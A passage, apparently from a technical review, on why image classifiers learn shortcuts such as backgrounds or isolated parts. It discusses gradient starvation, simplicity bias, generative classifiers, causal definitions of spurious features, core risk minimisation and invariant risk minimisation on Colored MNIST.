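Let *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ represents the wheels and *x*₂ the joined frame. Each training step changes *w*₂ in proportion to (1 − *p*)*x*₂. At the start, *z* is 0 and *p* is 0.5, so the error signal 1 − *p* is also 0.5. Suppose the network learns to detect wheels first, and *w*₁ grows until *z* reaches 4.6. Then *p* is 0.99 and the error signal is 0.01, so *w*₂ changes fifty times more slowly than it would have at the start. The same small signal also reaches the earlier layers, which would have to build the detector for the joined frame.

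*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. If *s*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* in the data and *z*ⱼ* is the trained network's response to feature *j*, then feature *i* starves feature *j* when

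d*z*ⱼ*/d(*sᵢ*²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature *i* leaves the network with a weaker response to feature *j*. The paper proves that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength. The proof uses a simplified model of very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their weights.

A small experiment in the same paper supports the mechanism. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly from left to right, it learned a curved boundary that used both directions. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, it used only the horizontal position. Longer training, other optimisers and standard regularisation methods didn't change this, but with a penalty on the squared logits, the network learned the curved boundary again. The penalty keeps *z* from growing without limit, so the error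 signal doesn't fade. The result is good evidence for the mechanism in a toy problem, though real networks learn many overlapping features at once.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the combined digits and photographs using a modified gradient descent that runs in several rounds. The middle layers of networks from late rounds held substantially more information about the photographs than those of networks from early rounds. Ordinary training had therefore left out a feature that the same kind of network could learn alongside the digits. In language models, several related methods did no better than combining independently trained networks.

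Gradient starvation affects only the examples that the easy feature gets right. On a counterexample, the network is confidently wrong and the error signal is close to 1. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* uses this to explain why networks trained with larger steps relied less on spurious features. Large steps make the logits grow quickly, which raises the loss on counterexamples and lowers it on the other examples. Suppose a network follows the spurious feature, 2.5% of the training examples contradict it, and the logit of the class it picks always leads by 2. The counterexamples then account for 30% of the total loss. If the lead grows to 6, they account for 98%, so training mostly consists of correcting them.

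Larger steps helped on several artificial datasets, on photographs of faces, and on Waterbirds. On ImageNet, networks trained with larger steps relied less on the background. Across datasets, the networks that did best once the spurious correlation was gone were those whose loss had at some point come mostly from counterexamples. This is only a correlation, and large steps also change training in other ways. If the explanation is right, larger steps help only when the training data includes counterexamples, which made up between 2.5% and 10% of the artificial datasets. Larger steps would not teach a network to reject five loose wheels if no training picture shows them.

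### What makes a feature easy?

Counting cuts works for artificial numbers but not for visual features such as grass or beaks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In their first experiments, each example had a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but took up a larger range of values in the input. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier, because some use of the shortcut is reasonable when the core feature is imperfect.

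The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did, for example when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its values were 64 times larger. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the shortcut. Networks without nonlinear units had little bias, but a single hidden layer with such units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of very wide two-layer networks, that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. They proved that networks with ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) are biased towards it in this model when both features predict equally well.

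The team then gave a ResNet-18 pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied more on whichever shape was larger. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even though the square predicted the label better. On the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each made a ResNet-18 better at recognising birds in front of the wrong background.

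Size could explain why a network uses the pasture rather than the cow, but not why it uses a flamingo's beak rather than the whole flamingo, because a part is always smaller than the whole. In another experiment, which is more relevant here, Hermann and colleagues passed the core feature through extra layers of random calculations before putting it into the input. The network then needed more computation to recover the feature, and this also increased the bias. The arrangement of parts presumably takes more computation to extract than the parts themselves.

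Simplicity bias favours different features depending on the task, and they aren't always local. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks trained to classify textures relied on a few coarse patterns of light and dark, although the fine detail predicted the labels better.

The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs *L* bits to describe, plus an average of *D* extra bits for each of the *N* labels to make up for its imperfect predictions, so its total cost is *L* + *N* × *D*. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a simple one once *N* exceeds

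(*L*_complex − *L*_simple) / (*D*_simple − *D*_complex).

Suppose a colour rule needs 100 bits plus 0.3 per picture, and a shape rule needs 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per picture. The shape rule needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 900/0.2 = 4,500 pictures. To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in which colour was an easy but unreliable cue to the label. As the training set grew, the networks switched from using the digit's colour to using its shape. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

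More data did not always help. Some of the pictures also had watermarks that revealed which environment they came from, and with enough data the networks learned to rely on these over shape. The watermarks improved predictions in the training environments but would be misleading in a new one. With less data, simplicity bias had kept the networks from relying on them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly found that the best level of simplicity bias differs between tasks.

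The formula also shows how missing counterexamples and simplicity bias could work together. If no training picture separates the points rule from the joined-frame rule, both have the same *D*, and the denominator is zero. Adding more photographs of complete bicycles then doesn't reduce the simpler rule's advantage. With a few counterexamples, the denominator is small but positive, and a large enough training set should overcome that advantage. This may be why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the perfect features. The training set was large enough for the networks to learn those features in isolation, but perhaps not large enough to overcome the advantage of simpler ones.

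Theorists still disagree about why training favours easy features. A common explanation is that training with this loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and that spurious features can help widen that margin. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found that the bias remained when they controlled the margin, so the margin can't be the only major reason. They also found shortcuts in linear networks, which were nearly unbiased in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible because Lim and colleagues studied shortcuts caused by having many more examples of one kind than another, not by one feature being easier to extract.

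### Can a CNN represent the arrangement at all?

Unlike BagNet, ordinary CNNs have receptive fields large enough to relate distant parts, but that doesn't prove they can learn to. The shuffling experiments by Farahat and colleagues (section 2) suggest they can, at least on line drawings, where the second network helped much less when the features were out of place.

Two controls make this result more convincing. To test whether the second network helped just by adding layers, the team also tried one with only 1 × 1 filters, which can't combine different positions. It raised accuracy only slightly. The other control tested whether shuffling lowers accuracy simply because the features are unfamiliar in their new places. Moving features only to neighbouring positions lowered accuracy much less than scattering them across the whole picture.

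CNNs can represent spatial relations, and whether they do depends on the training pictures. But even for drawings, they built only medium-sized features. When Farahat and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces of horse drawings that a network could still recognise, they found groups of pieces showing hair, heads in profile and legs.

They suggest that such features may be the most useful ones. A template for a complete horse would cause few false alarms, but few horses would match it exactly. A short edge would match every horse, but also nearly everything else. A head in profile is a good compromise. On this view, networks learn these features partly because animals change their pose and other things hide them, so even a network with unlimited ability to represent how parts are arranged might still learn part detectors.

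Switching to transformers doesn't remove the problem either. In Le and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 46–70% for three CNNs and 65–66% for two transformers. On the skin photographs, the transformers did worse than the CNNs. On the visual anagrams in section 3, two transformers of the same design differed widely in configural sensitivity after different training. Architecture still affects which features are easy to extract, as depth did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. But for ordinary CNNs and transformers, it seems to influence which features a network learns more than it limits which ones the network could learn.

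### Predicting the picture from the label

If the loss function is part of the cause, changing it should help even when the training pictures stay the same. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given the picture, and can stop learning once a few features are enough to predict the label. A generative classifier instead learns *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the picture *x* given the label *y*, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the highest *p*(*x* | *y*)*p*(*y*). To model a picture of a cow on grass well, it has to account for both the cow and the grass.

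Li, Kumar and Pathak built such classifiers from diffusion models in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025). To classify a picture, they added random noise to it, gave the model each possible label in turn and had it predict the noise. They chose the label that gave the smallest average error. For text, they used a language model that predicts a comment word by word, given its label. They trained all the networks from scratch and used no information about the spurious features.

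The table compares them with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks. "Shifted" means the group with the lowest accuracy, data from a new source, or both. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and blond men are rare in the training set. The Camelyon test set contains tissue slides from a new hospital, and the FMoW test set contains satellite pictures from a later period. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments.

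| Benchmark | Shifted, ordinary | Shifted, generative | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifted tests, by a wide margin on Waterbirds. They also beat three methods designed to counter spurious features, though on CelebA the best of these was only half a point behind. On CivilComments, they did almost 11 points worse on familiar data.

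To find the reason, Li and colleagues examined gradients on CivilComments. The ordinary classifier's gradients quickly faded for comments that fit the spurious pattern, as expected under gradient starvation, while the generative classifier's didn't. To test whether learning to predict text simply produces better features, they also trained an ordinary classifier to predict the text as well as the label. Its accuracy on the worst group stayed at about 35%, compared with 61% for a generative classifier of the same size and design. The image comparison is less controlled because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Larger ResNets didn't do better, but they still differ from a diffusion model in design.

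These results suggest that the loss function is part of the cause. They are weaker evidence about the role of missing counterexamples, because Waterbirds contains some. If every cow in the training data stood on grass, a generative classifier would learn both the cow and the grass, but the data wouldn't show which to rely on when the two point to different labels. The results also don't show how a generative classifier would respond to a jumbled bicycle, because the benchmarks contain no such pictures. Li and colleagues also say that classifying pictures this way takes an impractical amount of computation, since the model has to process each picture several times for every possible label.

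They used a simpler problem to find out when the generative approach works. Each example had a core feature that varied around a typical value for its class, a spurious feature that matched the class 90% of the time, and many features of pure noise. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis, a classical technique. When the core feature varied little, this method almost ignored the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression, the ordinary method, needed thousands of examples to do the same. When the core feature varied four times as much, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data, because it gives the most weight to whatever is most consistent within a class. A zebra's outline changes with every pose while its stripes stay much the same, so a generative classifier might also rely on the stripes.

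## Is an object's part a spurious feature?

Cat ears can be seen as either a core feature or a shortcut. They are part of the cat, and in ordinary photographs they nearly always indicate that a cat is present, so a network that uses them seems to be working as intended. But a child can wear cat ears on a headband. A network that labels the headband "cat" makes the same kind of mistake as one that labels an empty basket "cat", so in that sense the ears are as much a shortcut as the basket.

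Both answers have support in the literature, because researchers mean different things by "spurious". *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys 287 papers on the subject. In 44% of them, researchers objected to spurious correlations because they fail on new data, and in 36% because they are irrelevant to the task. Others objected because a person wouldn't use them or because they do harm, and some gave several reasons. Only 12 papers used the causal definition that is usual in statistics. Ears are clearly relevant to recognising cats, and people use them too, but whether they work on new data depends on the data. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation would hold in every possible dataset, so somebody has to decide which datasets matter.

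Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to occur with the object without being part of it. Ears are core by this definition, even if headbands can have them too. *Competency Problems* (2021), a paper about language, makes the much stricter assumption that no single feature should carry any information about the label on its own. Ears would fail this test, as would almost any other feature. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that single words meet this standard only under a perfect balance that real data hardly ever has. He concludes that no definition of spuriousness means much without knowledge of the task.

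### Ears and sofas in two environments

The definition in section 1 allows a more exact answer because it compares particular training data with particular test data. In an invented example, someone collects 1,000 photographs in each of two towns, half of them with a cat. Each town's photographs form an environment, meaning a set of data collected under one set of conditions.

| | Town A | Town B |
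|---|---|---|
| Pictures with cat-like ears | 500 | 500 |
| Cats among them | 490 | 490 |
| Probability of a cat, given ears | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Pictures with a sofa | 400 | 400 |
| Cats among them | 320 | 360 |
| Probability of a cat, given a sofa | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The sofa predicts a cat better in one town than in the other. With 400 sofas in each town, the gap of 0.10 is four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A training method that compares the towns can therefore reduce a network's reliance on sofas, even if no label marks the sofa as separate from the cat. The same comparison gives no reason to reduce the network's reliance on ears. Invariant risk minimisation, the subject of the next section, relies on comparisons of this kind.

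Now suppose someone uses the network at a fancy-dress party and photographs 500 cats and 500 people, and 490 of the people are wearing cat ears. The share of cats with visible ears is still 0.98, but the share of non-cats with ears has risen from 0.02 to 0.98. The probability of a cat given ears is now 490/980, or 0.5, so ears carry no information about whether a photo shows a cat. Under section 1's definition, ears are spurious for the party because they have become more common among non-cats, although they would have been core for a third ordinary town.

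Nobody could have predicted this from the two towns' data because, as with the loose wheels in section 5, no training picture shows the ears on their own. Each town does have ten pictures with ears but no cat, perhaps of foxes, and these contradict the rule "ears mean cat". But a network could handle them by also checking the length of the muzzle, and it would then still accept a rubber cat mask. Data from more towns wouldn't help if nobody there wore costume ears.

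The sofa cue looks unstable only because the towns differ. If the probability had been 0.90 in both, sofas would have seemed as reliable as ears, and a few costume parties in Town B would have made ears look unstable. Stability depends on which environments the data happen to come from. A stable correlation also doesn't imply a causal link. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so statisticians would call the correlation spurious, but it is reliable enough to predict one from the other.

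### Would adding ears make a cat?

Ears fail at the party because they aren't sufficient for a cat. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to measure this. To find the probability of sufficiency, take an example that has neither the feature nor the label, add the feature, and ask how likely the label is to become true. To find the probability of necessity, take an example that has both, change the feature, and ask how likely the label is to stop being true. If *Y*ₓ is the label an example would have after someone set its feature to *x*, and *x*′ is any other value, then

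sufficiency = P(*Y*ₓ = *y* | *X* = *x*′, *Y* ≠ *y*),

necessity = P(*Y*ₓ′ ≠ *y* | *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y*).

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they distinguish two kinds of spurious features. Some are irrelevant, such as a director's name in a film review, because changing the name doesn't change the opinion. Others, such as the word "not", are often necessary but not sufficient. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but a sentence that contains it can still be positive.

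A cat's ears resemble the director's name. Putting ears on a child doesn't produce a cat, so their sufficiency is close to 0 and their spuriousness close to 1. Taking the ears off a cat doesn't turn it into something else, so their necessity is also close to 0. Both scores are low even though ears are a useful feature, because ears are evidence of a cat, not a cause of one. This difference is easy to miss in everyday language. If every cat has ears, then having ears is a logically necessary condition for being a cat. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) explains that the logical relations don't carry over to causes, so a necessary condition need not be a necessary cause.

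Sufficiency for the label also differs from sufficiency for the network's answer, which section 4 discussed. In a part-only response, ears are enough for the network to answer "cat", even though ears can be present without a cat. Hiding the ears of a real cat is a poor test for this, because a network that answers "cat" when shown only ears might also keep answering "cat" when the ears are hidden. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that features can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, since the rest of the input may also contain important features.

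Experiments by Joshi and colleagues suggest that removing a network's ear detector would be the wrong way to stop it from responding to parts alone. They studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence often follows from one that shares most of its words, but "the doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "the actor paid the doctor", which has the same words in a different order, much as a jumbled picture of a cat has the same parts in a different arrangement. A language model's accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed information about shared words from its internal representation, but changed little when they removed information about a pair of exclamation marks they had planted as a misleading cue.

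They also balanced the training data so that neither cue predicted the label. The exclamation marks became harder to detect in the model's representation, while shared words remained as easy to detect as before. The model still needed the shared words because the task depends on how the words combine. Similarly, a network that checks whether ears sit on a cat's head presumably needs to detect ears, so it would have to learn when ears aren't enough. This is an inference from language to vision, which these experiments didn't test.

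Joshi and colleagues also report the same model's scores on sentence pairs that shared most of their words but didn't follow from each other. It scored 93.6% on pairs from the ordinary dataset and 56.2% on pairs from a specially written test. They attribute much of the gap to unfamiliar grammar in the special test. Photographs of costume ears pose a similar problem for testing, since the headband or face paint may confuse a network, as well as the ears.

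### Cats, foxes and short mouths

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, applied these ideas to image classification. They object that earlier methods look for features with a stable relation to the label without considering whether those features are necessary and sufficient for it. In their example of telling cats from foxes, a short mouth is both necessary and sufficient for the label "cat". Pointed ears are necessary but not sufficient, because foxes have them too, and cat feet are sufficient but not necessary, because many pictures of cats don't show the feet.

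They combine the two properties in the probability of necessary and sufficient causes (PNS), which also comes from Pearl. It compares a feature value *c* with an alternative value *c̄*:

PNS = sufficiency × P(*C* = *c̄*, *Y* ≠ *y*) + necessity × P(*C* = *c*, *Y* = *y*).

Nobody can observe what label a picture would have had with a different feature. Under two assumptions, however, the formula reduces to quantities that one can count:

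PNS = P(*Y* = *y* | *C* = *c*) − P(*Y* = *y* | *C* = *c̄*).

Suppose a collection contains 100 pictures each of cats, foxes and floppy-eared spaniels, and the feet are visible in half of the cat pictures. The simpler formula then gives these values.

| Feature | Probability of a cat with it | Probability of a cat without it | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Visible cat feet | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
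| Short mouth | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A stable feature has the same error rate everywhere, but that rate can be high. If pointed ears had a value of 0.5 in every town, they would be stable, and a network that relied on them alone would still classify every fox as a cat.

The simpler formula assumes monotonicity and exogeneity. Monotonicity means that changing the feature from *c̄* to *c* can push the label in only one direction. Exogeneity means that the label's probability is the same whether we force the feature to take a value or observe it with that value. Exogeneity fails for costume ears. In Town A, the probability of a cat is 0.98 with ears and 0.02 without, so the formula gives ears a nearly perfect PNS of 0.96. But forcing ears onto 490 party guests produces no cats, so the causal value is close to 0. Foxes in the data lower the PNS because they show that ears aren't sufficient for a cat,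 but costume ears that nobody has photographed don't affect it.

Yang and colleagues' main theorem has the same limit. It bounds the risk on new data using the risk on the training data, plus a term for examples that the training distribution could never produce. That term is the share of such examples multiplied by the worst possible risk on them. At the party, costume ears make up 49% of the pictures, and the theorem holds even if the network gets every one of those pictures wrong.

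Their training method, CaSN, turns each picture into a list of numbers *c* and generates an altered list *c̄*. The classifier is trained to predict the correct label from *c* and a different label from *c̄*, while another part of the program searches for the *c̄* that makes this hardest. The two lists must be at least a distance *δ* apart, because Yang and colleagues assume that pictures with different labels never have nearly identical representations. CaSN makes these alterations inside the network, so training never includes an actual picture of ears without a cat.

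On artificial data, the learned representation had a distance correlation of 0.90 with the necessary and sufficient cause and 0.13 with the spurious feature. When the researchers tied the spurious feature more closely to the true cause, these correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.37. The gains on pictures were small. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, CaSN averaged 86.0% on unseen styles, compared with 85.5% for ERM. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, CaSN scored 77.2% and ERM scored 77.5%, although two variants of CaSN reached about 78%. On animals with misleading backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.3%, but accuracy on the worst group rose only from 8.3% to 9.7%. These results give little reason to think that the method solves even the background problem, and none of the benchmarks includes pictures of parts without their object.

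### Mountains, marmots and dogs' legs

Singla and Feizi had crowd workers decide which features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were spurious. For the features that contributed most to each class, workers looked at the image regions that activated them and said whether each region showed the main object, a separate object or the background. In an early version, the researchers described a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. That description is essentially a test of whether a feature is necessary, and it would make ears spurious too. The researchers then asked whether a feature was part of the object instead, which made limbs a core feature.

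*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to five features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature to be core and 630 to be spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15.

One feature that seems to respond to mountains was spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". Spurious features therefore have to be listed separately for each class rather than once for the whole network. Deleting this feature might stop the network from labeling empty slopes as marmots, but it would also make the network worse at recognizing volcanoes.

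Even a list like that wouldn't settle the matter for parts. A wheel is part of a bicycle, so this definition makes it a core feature for "bicycle", as it is for ImageNet's "car wheel" class. Yet a loose wheel can be a complete example of "car wheel", while it is only ever part of a bicycle. A core feature belongs to the object but may not be enough to identify it.

The annotations are more useful for measuring reliance on surroundings. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes. Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In a later test of 42 networks, with a different measure, transformers depended more on the surroundings than CNNs did.

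Singla and colleagues also used the annotations for training. Their method, core risk minimisation, minimises the average loss on pictures with noise everywhere except in the core regions:

loss(*f*(*x* + *z* ⊙ (1 − *c*)), *y*).

Here *z* is random noise and *c* is a mask that equals 1 at core pixels and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by 1 − *c* keeps the noise away from the core. The researchers didn't want to rule out context altogether. For example, when the glare of a flame hides a matchstick, the flame is good evidence that the matchstick is there. When the core isn't visible or nobody has marked it, the method is supposed to reduce to ordinary training.

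They combined the noise with a penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the core.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Core risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Noise outside the core | 52.0% | 63.9% |
| Noise on the core | 12.1% | 9.0% |

Training made the network rely less on the surroundings without reducing its ordinary accuracy. But it could also make the network more likely to respond to a part alone, because the masks come from regions that activate individual features and often cover only some of the object. If the mask for a cat covers just its head, training rewards the network for answering "cat" when the head is clear and the body is noisy. The effect may be small, since the mild noise leaves the body partly visible, but Singla and colleagues didn't measure it.

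### Which changes expose which cue

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes stress tests, in which a researcher changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the prediction changes. Moving a cat to a beach is one such test, but erasing all of the cat except its ears is not, because the correct answer changes too and a network that still predicts "cat" is wrong. Testing for spurious correlations and testing for responses to isolated parts therefore require different pictures.

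| Change from the training data | Example | Reliance it exposes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object in a new place | Cat on a beach | Surroundings | Miss |
| Usual place without the object | Empty sofa | Surroundings | False alarm |
| Loose part in a neutral place | Cat ears on a bare table | Parts | False alarm |
| Favourite part hidden, usual place | Cat on a sofa with its ears covered | Parts, unless the sofa makes up for them | Miss |
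| Loose part in the usual place | Child in cat ears on a sofa | Either or both | False alarm |
| Favourite part hidden, new place | Cat on a beach with its ears covered | Either or both | Miss |

Jumbled parts also expose reliance on parts, but they need a separate test, for the reason given in section 1.

A network that recognised cats only by their ears would do well on any test that just moves cats to new places, because the ears move with the cat. Similarly, if beaks were enough to tell the two kinds of bird in Waterbirds apart, a network that used only beaks could get a perfect score on the hardest group, where the backgrounds are mismatched. A method that improves such scores may have replaced reliance on surroundings with reliance on parts. Networks that are more sensitive to the arrangement of parts tend to rely more on the foreground, as section 3 described, but the table shows why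 neither guarantees the other.

The ears, the sofa, or the two together could have caused the false alarm on the child. To separate the two cues, a researcher could photograph the child with and without the ears, both on the sofa and against a bare wall. If the network outputs "cat" whenever the ears are present, the ears are enough to cause the error. If it does so only when the ears and the sofa appear together, neither cue is enough alone, and testing just one of them would have missed the problem.

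The two failures also differ in how easy they are to find using training data. Ordinary collections usually contain some sofas without cats, as both towns did, and a method can give those pictures more weight or compare how common they are. Loose ears may not appear in any picture, and then someone has to photograph them, generate them or cut them out of existing images.

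## Can invariant risk minimisation make a network require the whole object?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to use only features whose relation to the label stays the same in every training environment. In section 6's example, comparing the two towns gave a reason to reject the sofa as a feature, but not the ears. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM in 2019, in the same paper as the example of the cow on the beach. Later work has found serious problems with the method.

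### One classifier for every environment

Ordinary training pools the pictures from all sources and shuffles them. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys information about which correlations are unstable. If 80% of cows stand in green pastures in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the pooled pictures show only a strong link between cows and green. IRM keeps the environments apart so that training can use the difference.

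The method treats a network as two components. A representation Φ turns each picture into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. If *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) is their average loss in environment *e*, the full method is

minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

provided that in every training environment *e*, no other classifier *w̄* has a lower loss *R*ₑ(*w̄* ∘ Φ).

The sum is what ERM minimises when all environments count equally, and invariant risk minimisation adds the constraint. The constraint holds if freezing Φ and retraining the classifier on pictures from any single environment never improves on *w* in that environment. A representation that encodes only whether there is a sofa fails, because the best classifier for Town A gives a picture with a sofa a 0.80 probability of showing a cat, and the best one for Town B gives it 0.90.

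With the usual loss functions, the best prediction for a picture depends only on the expected label of pictures with the same features. The constraint then amounts to

Eₑ[*Y* | Φ(*X*) = *h*] = Eₑ′[*Y* | Φ(*X*) = *h*]

for every pair of environments *e* and *e*′ and every feature value *h* that occurs in both. It places no condition on feature values that occur in only one environment, and several later criticisms start from this gap.

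A representation that gives every picture the same value also satisfies the constraint in the two towns, since half the pictures in each show a cat. Minimising the loss rules out this representation because it predicts badly. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate predictor among the stable ones.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables. *X*₁ causes *Y*, which equals *X*₁ plus noise, and *Y* causes *X*₂, which equals *Y* plus noise. If the variance of *X*₁ and of the noise added to *Y* is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the best linear prediction of *Y* from both inputs gives *X*₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from *X*₁ alone gives *X*₁ a weight of 1 in both. ERM would rely heavily on *X*₂, because it is the better predictor in the training data, and would fail wherever something else changed *X*₂.

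### From the constraint to a penalty

Checking the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment again after each change to Φ. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w *R*ₑ(*w* · Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at *w* = 1.

Here Φ is the whole network and outputs the prediction itself, such as a logit. The classifier *w* is now a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies this output. The gradient ∇_w *R*ₑ is the rate at which the loss in environment *e* would change if *w* moved away from 1. If it is zero, making all the predictions in that environment slightly more or less extreme wouldn't reduce the loss. λ is the weight of the penalty, and with λ = 0 the method is ERM.

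For example, a sofa rule fitted to both towns together is overconfident in Town A and underconfident in Town B. Scaling its outputs down would lower the loss in Town A, and scaling them up would lower it in Town B, so the gradient is nonzero in both towns and the penalty is positive.

A more obvious penalty would measure how far *w* is from the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because, unlike the gradient penalty, it doesn't change smoothly near the right answer. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier gives that feature an ever larger weight, so the distance grows, then drops to zero when the feature disappears.

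They also proved a guarantee for linear problems. If *d* is the number of inputs and *r* the number of independent features that Φ keeps, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all possible ones, as long as there are more than

*d* − *r* + *d*/*r*

training environments. With 10 inputs and 5 features, this means more than 7. Applied to the raw pixels of a 224-pixel colour photograph and 1,000 features, it would mean nearly 150,000. The environments also have to differ in enough ways, so splitting one dataset at random doesn't help.

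The paper has no such guarantee for nonlinear networks. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but they couldn't prove it. In their experiments, two environments were often enough.

### Red and green digits

The best-known of those experiments is Colored MNIST, which uses pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers label the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flip a random 25% of the labels. They colour each digit red or green according to its resulting label, but use the wrong colour for 20% of digits in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

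| How often the cue gives the right label | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The flipped labels make colour a better predictor than shape during training, so even a network that recognises every digit perfectly can reduce its training error by using colour. But colour's reliability differs between the two training environments, which IRM can detect.

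| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Colour alone would give 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test, so the ERM network relied mostly on colour. The IRM network's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than the ERM network's, but its test accuracy was within about 6 points of that of a network given no colour information.

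This experiment tests whether a network uses colour or shape, but not whether it needs the whole digit. A network that told the digits apart by short pieces of stroke, ignoring their arrangement, would be just as stable as one that used the complete digit. No picture contains a loose stroke or a jumbled digit, so the 66.9% accuracy doesn't show whether the network would reject one.

The result also partly depends on how the researchers chose the training settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the researchers chose the IRM settings with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, but chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. With random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on this task. But the IRMv1 network chosen by its training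 objective, without using the test environment, did worse than always predicting zero.

### Errors that cancel out

Kamath and colleagues also showed that a predictor can satisfy IRMv1 but violate the full constraint. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each +1 or −1, like the label. In their example, shape differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour differs from the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

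As λ grows, the best solution for IRMv1 approaches a predictor that outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate +1, but 0.29 when shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, so it uses colour. The average labels of the pictures that receive each output show that the predictor isn't stable.

| Output | Average label, environment 1 | Average label, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
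| 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Both rows differ between the environments, so the predictor violates the full constraint. The penalty is still zero because it depends on only one number per environment. The higher output is slightly too high in both environments and the lower one is too low, and the two errors cancel in the gradient.

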